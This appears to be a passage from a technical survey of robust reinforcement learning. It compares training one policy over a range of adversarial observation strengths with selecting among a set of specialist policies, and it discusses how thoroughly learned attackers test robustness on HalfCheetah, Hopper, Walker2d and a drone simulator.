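At p = 1 the adversary cannot lower the agent's return at all, and at p = 0 it can lower the return to the worst case. If the nominal return in one state is 100, the worst is 20 and p = 0.6, the attack must leave the agent able to get a return of 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

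Finding the best policy for every possible attack would be far too slow, so the method asks what a slightly older copy of the agent would earn. The copy's weights move part of the way towards the current agent's after each round. At each step, the method does the following:

1. One critic predicts the copy's return with no attacks and with constant attacks at the maximum magnitude. These two predictions set the threshold.
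2. A second critic predicts the return if the adversary attacks at a given magnitude now and keeps to the preservation rule afterwards.
3. The method checks 40 magnitudes, starting with the maximum and making each one 25% smaller than the last. It finds the largest whose predicted return meets the threshold.
4. It draws the actual magnitude at random from a distribution that puts 99% of the draws below that value, then shifts the observation by that amount in a harmful direction.

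With a maximum of 0.3, the second critic might predict the following in the example state:

| Magnitude | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.169 | 0.127 | 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 45 | 57 | 65 | 71 | 78 |
| At least 68? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The largest acceptable magnitude in this state is 0.127. The random draws are skewed towards small values, so the average attack here has a magnitude of only about 0.027. The draws occasionally exceed 0.127, which gives the critics examples of attacks that are too strong. The largest acceptable magnitude might be 0.02 on a bridge and the full 0.3 in a safe area.

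Most training attacks are therefore much weaker than the maximum. Even where the full 0.3 is acceptable, only about 5% of the draws exceed 0.2, the highest magnitude in the HalfCheetah tests. The agents that did well at 0.2 had thus trained mostly on weaker attacks, although 5% of 30 million steps would still be 1.5 million examples.

The preservation level also affects whether the agent learns to avoid danger. Ignoring a small correction term, the agent should prefer a safer option only if the reward it gains in the worst case is more than p/(1 − p) times the reward it gives up when there is no attack. At p = 0.6, this factor is 1.5. The long route in the earlier example earns 3 points less than the bridge when there is no adversary, so it would have to earn over 4.5 points more in the worst case. If the adversary's maximum α is 0.5, the long route is only 2 points better, so the agent keeps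 using the bridge. If the maximum is 1, the bridge earns nothing and the long route still earns 7, so the agent switches. The designer therefore has to choose a sensible maximum. If it is so high that the worst attack destroys all the reward on every route, the agent has no reason to prefer safer routes.

On HalfCheetah, preservation levels between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns over the whole range of test magnitudes, and 0.6 did best. The researchers tried several combinations to choose this level, the maximum of 0.3, and the upper cut-off of 0.5 for the random draws. The method therefore still requires a search for good settings, although a designer may find a share of the return easier to judge than a shift in normalised sensor readings.

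### A drone trained on gradually stronger attacks

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025, revised 2026), Panda, Perrusquía and Guo used a fixed training schedule in the same kind of drone simulator as the selector based on value shifts. They started with a policy trained against disturbed actions at α = 0.1, then exposed it to false observations, raising ε from 2.0 to 5.0 in 13 stages spaced 0.25 apart.

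At each stage, they tried to stop the critic from drifting too far from the previous stage's critic. They adjusted the new critic so that its prediction errors had nearly the same distribution as the old one's, measured by the Wasserstein distance. A prediction error is the difference between the value a critic predicts and the reward plus the value it predicts one step later.

Matching the new critic's error distribution to the old critic's doesn't make the new critic accurate. If the old critic's errors in three situations are 1, 2 and 3 and the new critic's are 3, 1 and 2, the distance between the distributions is zero even though the error has changed in every situation. Nothing else trained the critic to reduce its errors during these stages. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, though the method may still keep the critic stable.

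The tests used false satellite-navigation signals, which the drone had not met in training. In the first test, the signal shifted the drone's apparent position by a constant amount. The curriculum policy reached its destination in about 99–100% of flights at every level of air traffic, while the best robust baseline did so in about 20–24%. An ordinary DDPG policy with no adversarial training did better than that baseline but far worse than the curriculum policy. Adversarial training can therefore be worse than none when the drone later meets a different disturbance.

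Two of the weakest baselines failed on almost every flight. One trained on false observations at a single strength, ε = 4.0, and the other at five strengths spread evenly from 0 to 5. The second baseline's failure shows that a wide range of training strengths isn't enough by itself. But both baselines trained for only about 100 episodes or fewer, which may have been too few. Their success rates without false observations would help settle this, since a poorly trained drone could fail with or without them.

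A flight counts as a success here if the drone arrives within 500 steps, even if it flies too close to another aircraft. In the second test, the false signal made nearby obstacles seem further away, and most drones still arrived. The curriculum policy earned the highest rewards, and its median flight took up to 22% fewer steps than that of the best robust baseline. It also had the smallest difference between perceived and true clearance.

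Panda and colleagues had already used a constant false signal to choose the policy. Of the policies saved at ε = 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0, they kept the one from 4.0 because its number of conflicts under that signal was lowest and most consistent. All three earned similar rewards, so this choice probably explains little of the large gain in arrivals.

They also found that increases of 0.25 worked better than increases of 1.0 or 2.0. But increases of 1.0 allow only four stages between 2.0 and 5.0, and increases of 2.0 allow only two. If each stage had the same number of episodes, the policy with the smallest increases trained for more than three times as long as the others, and the extra training could explain why it did better.

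### Giving the policy the strength as an input

In a simulator, the designer always knows the adversary's strength and can easily add it to the policy's inputs. One network can then learn to act cautiously at high strengths and faster at low ones, and can also learn behaviour suited to strengths between the values on a training grid. The closest evidence is the humanoid robot that did better, even outside the training range, when its walking policy received estimates of the disturbances.

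Kobayashi points out that policies of this kind need at least as much training as those trained on random conditions. After deployment, the estimator also takes computing time, and its mistakes affect the robot's behaviour. In the three-route example, an agent that estimates α = 0.2 when the true value is 0.6 takes the short route and earns 4, whereas the middle route, which needs no estimate, would earn 6.1.

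Training with realistic errors in the estimate could help, because the policy would learn how much to rely on it. If the estimate were pure noise, the policy would learn to ignore it and behave like one trained on random strengths. This protection depends on the errors being similar after deployment, and an adversary that can falsify the sensors may make them different.

### Comparing the costs with those of a policy set

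One policy usually takes less training than several, but the difference depends on how the designer builds the set. Each reward-preserving HalfCheetah agent took 50 million steps, 20 million of them without attacks. Five specialists that shared those 20 million would need 170 million in total. Trying three preservation levels would raise the single agent's total to 110 million. The five HalfCheetah policies in PROTECTED took only 7.5 million steps because each new policy started from the one before it. This shows that a set can be trained in few steps, but not that the set was more efficient, because the algorithms were different.

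After deployment, the single policy has a clearer advantage, mainly because an agent with a set of policies loses return while it learns which one to use. This learning took up to 800 episodes in the PROTECTED experiments. Storing a few small networks is rarely a problem, and a set also runs only one network at a time if the selector chooses once per episode. The drone curriculum took 2.35 hours of extra training on one graphics card and added no computation in flight.

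A policy set is more useful when no adversary is present. It can include an ordinary policy with a high nominal return, and the agent loses almost no return once the selector has found that policy. A single policy may have to compromise, as on the middle route, but the compromise can be small. In the main HalfCheetah test, the best reward-preserving agent beat the specialists both with and without attacks, so even a perfect selector choosing among the specialists would have done worse.

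Training one policy over a range of strengths makes the most sense when the strength changes quickly, when a failed trial does serious harm or when similar behaviour works at every strength. A set of specialists is more attractive when different strengths require very different behaviour and the agent has an easy, reliable way to tell them apart. The designer can also include a policy trained over the range in the set. The agent could start with that policy and switch to a specialist only when it has strong evidence that the specialist would do better.

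### When only existing policies can be used

Training one policy over a range of strengths is sometimes not an option. A supplier may provide trained policies without the simulator or permission to change their weights, or a regulator may have approved particular networks and require new tests for any other. A robot may also meet an unfamiliar disturbance in the middle of a task, when there is no time to train. In these cases, the agent can only select among the policies it has or combine their actions. Averaging their weights would create a new network, which might need approval.

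A designer who already has trained policies can still train one of them over a range of strengths, given its weights and a good simulator. Both the reward-preserving method and the drone curriculum started from an existing policy.

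## How far can the measured gains be trusted?

Most of the returns in the earlier sections were measured under the most damaging attack the researchers found, which may do far less harm than the most damaging attack possible. Apart from chance variation, a measured robustness profile can therefore overestimate a policy's worst-case return but not underestimate it. If the researchers found only weak attacks at every adversary strength, the profile is high and flat, like a robust policy's.

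### Why each strength needs its own attack

A learned attack finds weaknesses in the policy it was trained against and may miss those of another policy. It is also trained at one strength and may miss weaknesses that appear only at another. Suppose a robot earns 1,000 points undisturbed and has two weaknesses. A false tilt reading makes it waste energy, so it loses 50 points at an error of 0.05 and 100 points at 0.10. A false distance reading has no effect until the error exceeds 0.08, when the robot walks into a wall and loses 800 points. An attack trained at 0.05 would learn to falsify the tilt reading. Reused at 0.10, it would lower the score by 100 points, although falsifying the distance reading would lower it by 800.

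An attacker trained at ε = 0.05 learns to falsify the tilt, but its training doesn't teach it which way to push the distance reading. If a tester doubles the size of that attacker's shifts, the robot still earns 900 points at ε = 0.10, and its scores look almost flat across strengths. An attacker trained at 0.10 could learn to falsify the distance reading so that the robot hits the wall and earns only 100 points.

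Training a new attacker doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, point out that a single adversary trained by following gradients can get stuck on a mediocre attack. Their method, ROLAH, trains the agent against a group of adversaries and maximises its average return over the few that do the most damage. On HalfCheetah, RARL had a normalised return of 0.72 with no disturbance and 0.76 when random noise disturbed its actions, so the noise test alone would have made it look completely robust. ROLAH also had a return of 0.76 under random noise. When the researchers trained adversaries against each finished policy, using ten random seeds, the returns fell to 0.52 for ROLAH and 0.19 for RARL.

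Testing a policy against many attackers helps, but strong attackers may be rare. If a fraction q of randomly drawn attackers come close to the worst case, m draws will miss all of them with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. With q = 1%, a tester needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of including at least one strong attacker.

Some benchmarks use no learned attacks. *RoAd-RL* tests several strengths and seeds, but its attacks use the policy's gradient at the current observation and don't account for later steps. They are also based on the policy alone and change the observation before the defence filters it. One defence, which averages the last three observations, may therefore do well partly because the attacks aren't designed to counter the averaging.

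### Two studies with 2,328 attackers

In September 2026, the same three researchers published two studies that tested robust training methods much more thoroughly than usual, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Between them, the studies cover eleven methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each method faced 2,328 attackers of three kinds on each robot:

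- 1,296 used PA-AD, which trains an adversary to choose a harmful action and then calculates a false observation that leads the agent towards it.
- 600 used SA-RL, the learned attack from 2021, in which the adversary chooses the false observation directly.
- 432 used Robust SARSA (RS), which trains a network to estimate future return and steers the agent towards actions with low estimates.

These came from 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three seeds for each combination. Earlier work typically used 30 to 216 attackers. For PA-AD and SA-RL, Liu and colleagues reported the strongest of 108 attackers.

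The most damaging kind of attack differed between methods. The table shows the lowest return of three methods on Walker2d under each kind of attack. PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD, Advis estimates worst-case returns from ordinary training data, and RaC-Mono adjusts the weight on robustness during training.

| Method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
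| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |

A test with SA-RL alone would have put PA-ATLA far ahead of Advis, with 81% of its undisturbed return intact. RS reverses that order.

The best settings for an attack also depend on the policy it targets. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* ran 432 PA-AD settings against six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each, or about 22 settings. The lists had low Jaccard similarity (the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on either), so attacks tuned against one defence can make the others look more robust than they are. The best settings may also change with strength, but neither study tested this.

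An appendix does vary the strength, using only RS attacks. It gives these returns for Advis and for the penalty method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020:

| Robot and training strength | Method | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | Penalty | 1,366 | 1,363 | 1,079 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Advis | 2,006 | 1,613 | 1,116 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Penalty | 803 | 410 | 107 |
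| Walker2d, 0.05 | Advis | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 |

Advis's return under attack on Walker2d fell by 71% when the adversary was twice as strong as in training. On Hopper, its lead over the penalty method shrank from 640 points at strength 0.05 to 37 at 0.10, which is negligible given standard deviations above 500.

The penalty method's profile on Hopper looks flat between strengths 0.05 and 0.075, but in the main results SA-RL reduced its return at 0.075 to 1,129. Without SA-RL results for Hopper at 0.05, we can't tell whether the true profile is flat but lower, or falls between the two strengths. On Walker2d, SA-RL at 0.05 reduced the penalty method's return to 401, doing about as much damage as RS did at 0.075.

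In these studies, the researchers trained each method with only three seeds. They also used the full set of attackers to choose the best version of each method, then reported its results against those same attackers. The chosen version is partly lucky, so its reported returns are probably a little too high. None of the eleven methods selects among policies, so no set of policies has been tested this thoroughly.

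They also found errors in the code behind earlier comparisons. The penalty method can search for the false observation that changes the policy's behaviour most. The search starts at the true observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move. The original program made this noise far too small early in training, when ε is small, and later programs built on it have the same mistake. Some published baselines may therefore have trained against a weaker search than intended.

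### What an average can hide

An average can conceal rare disasters. Suppose two policies run for five episodes each under attack:

| Policy | Returns | Mean | Median | Mean of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 900, 880, 870, 860, 40 | 710 | 870 | 450 |
| H | 700, 690, 680, 670, 660 | 680 | 680 | 665 |

Policy G has the higher mean and median, although it failed almost completely in one episode. The last column is a tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the mean over the worst 40% of episodes. A 20% tail would cover only the worst episode, in which Policy G scored 40 and the other policy scored 660.

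*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* takes tail averages over attackers instead of episodes. In one comparison, five agents each faced 432 PA-AD attackers. One agent ranked first by both mean and median return, but some attackers reduced its return to near zero. Another agent never failed this badly, and the researchers considered it the most robust. The ranking can also depend on the share of attackers included in the tail average. On Walker2d, Advis beat the penalty method when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but did worse when it covered more.

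A tail average over attackers can still miss failures in individual episodes. Each attacker ran for 1,000 episodes, and its score is the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the returns. If a robot fell in 200 of those episodes, all 200 would be discarded. A designer who cares about such failures should therefore also report the share of episodes that end in one.

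Tail averages also depend on which attackers the tester includes. With 100 attackers, the average over the worst 10% covers ten. If the tester adds 900 that do no damage, it covers all 100 original attackers, including the 90 milder ones, so the score rises although the policy hasn't changed. Adding harmless attackers doesn't change the minimum return, but the minimum depends on a single attacker and is more sensitive to chance. Tail averages are therefore comparable only between policies that faced the same range of attack settings.

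### Can an attacker exploit the selector?

If the agent can choose among several policies, an attack has to work against whichever one the agent settles on. Liu and colleagues write the objective of an attacker who knows the policy set as

min over ν [ max over mixes w of J(w, ν) ].

For a fixed attack ν, the agent's best mix puts all its weight on the best policy, so the attacker looks for the attack under which even the best policy earns little. In training, the attacker repeatedly finds the policy that currently does best and adjusts the attack to lower that policy's return. An invented set of two policies, X and Y, shows the result:

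| Attack | Policy X | Policy Y | Better policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 650 | 650 |
| 2 | 700 | 250 | 700 |
| 3 | 450 | 500 | 500 |

Attack 1 does the most damage to X, and attack 2 does the most to Y. But an attacker who has to use one attack throughout, and expects the agent to find its best response, chooses attack 3.

The attacker can do better by varying the attack. If it picks attack 1 or attack 2 at random before each episode, X and Y both average 450 points, and no selector can average more without knowing which attack is coming. The objective allows this randomising, but training a single neural network as the attacker may not produce it.

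A selector that follows a predictable rule can do much worse. If the attacker knows which policy comes next, it can use attack 1 against X and attack 2 against Y, so the agent earns 200 or 250 points in every episode. EXP3 draws its policy at random to prevent this. But once EXP3 gives one policy nearly all the weight, the attacker can guess the next draw and switch to the attack that hurts that policy most.

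Any selector that learns from past episodes needs at least one bad episode to notice such a switch, and usually many more if returns are noisy. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 300, the walking robot needed about 36 trial episodes to tell policies A and B apart at α = 0.3. If the attack changed every 50 episodes, the robot would spend most of its time on these trials. The changing attacks that Liu and colleagues tested switched on a schedule or at random, so their results don't show how well the selector handles an attacker that watches its choices.

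EXP3's regret guarantee doesn't cover an attacker that reacts to the agent's choices. Against attacks fixed in advance, it compares the agent only with the best single policy in the set. It also applies only to the average over many episodes, so it doesn't limit the damage in any one of them.

The regret guarantee also applies at strengths not used in training, because it requires only that returns stay within known limits. But if every policy in the set fails at such a strength, the agent can have zero regret and still fail in every episode. In that case, the optimality gap matters more than the selector, and measuring the gap requires a test at that strength.

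### A test that would answer the question

Researchers could run the missing experiment on HalfCheetah by training one policy at each of three ceilings on the observation error, ε = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. They would then test the policies at 0.075 and 0.125, which lie between the trained strengths, and at 0 and 0.20, which lie outside them. They would not use results at these four held-out strengths to choose training settings or decide which version of a policy to keep.

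At each strength, the test needs four kinds of agent besides the individual policies. The table gives invented returns at ε = 0.125:

| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| Reference policy trained at 0.125 | 4,600 |
| Oracle selector, which always uses the best policy in the set | 4,300 |
| Real selector, including the episodes it spends learning | 4,000 |
| One policy trained over the whole range | 4,200 |

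In this example, the oracle scores 300 points below the reference policy because no policy in the set was trained at this strength. The real selector scores another 300 points lower because it has to find the right policy. The single policy beats the real selector but not the oracle, so a better selector could make the set worthwhile. The researchers should choose the oracle's policy on separate episodes from those used to score it, because picking the higher of two noisy averages would inflate the oracle's score.

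The set of three policies and the single policy should have the same total training budget and the same effort spent tuning their settings. If each policy in the set trains for 20 million steps, the single policy should train for 60 million. Training the single policy with the adaptive method from *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* would make the comparison demanding, since that method already beat fixed-strength specialists on this robot.

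The researchers should train new attackers against every agent at each non-zero strength. Attackers against the set should use the best-response objective, and some should also train against the working selector, with access to its past choices. Because ε is a ceiling, any attack found at 0.075 is also allowed at 0.125 and 0.20, so the test should include it at those strengths. If a profile still rises with strength, the cause must be chance. The researchers should also use different attack settings for choosing the agents and for the final test.

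Three training runs per method wouldn't be enough to establish a difference of a few hundred points. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 500, the difference between two methods' average returns has a standard error of about 408 points with three runs each. Researchers would need 23 runs of each method for a 300-point difference to be twice its standard error.

Computing time limits the number of attackers. Each of the three non-zero held-out strengths has six targets: the three policies, the set, the single policy and the reference policy. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports 1,382 CPU-hours for 2,328 attackers against one policy. At that rate, 100 attackers per target at each strength would take about 24,600 CPU-hours over 23 runs, compared with about 33,200 for that study's own evaluation. This doesn't include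 training the agents, and attackers that train against a working selector would probably take more computing time.

Testing against only 100 of the 2,328 attackers could miss the strongest ones. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, random searches of up to 56 RS settings never beat the full grid of 144, although the larger searches came closer. The researchers could therefore test every run against 100 attackers and a few runs against all 2,328, to check whether the ranking changes.

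The comparison between the oracle and the single policy should come first, because it doesn't depend on any particular selector. If the single policy matches or beats the oracle at all four held-out strengths, a better selector can't make this set of policies worthwhile.
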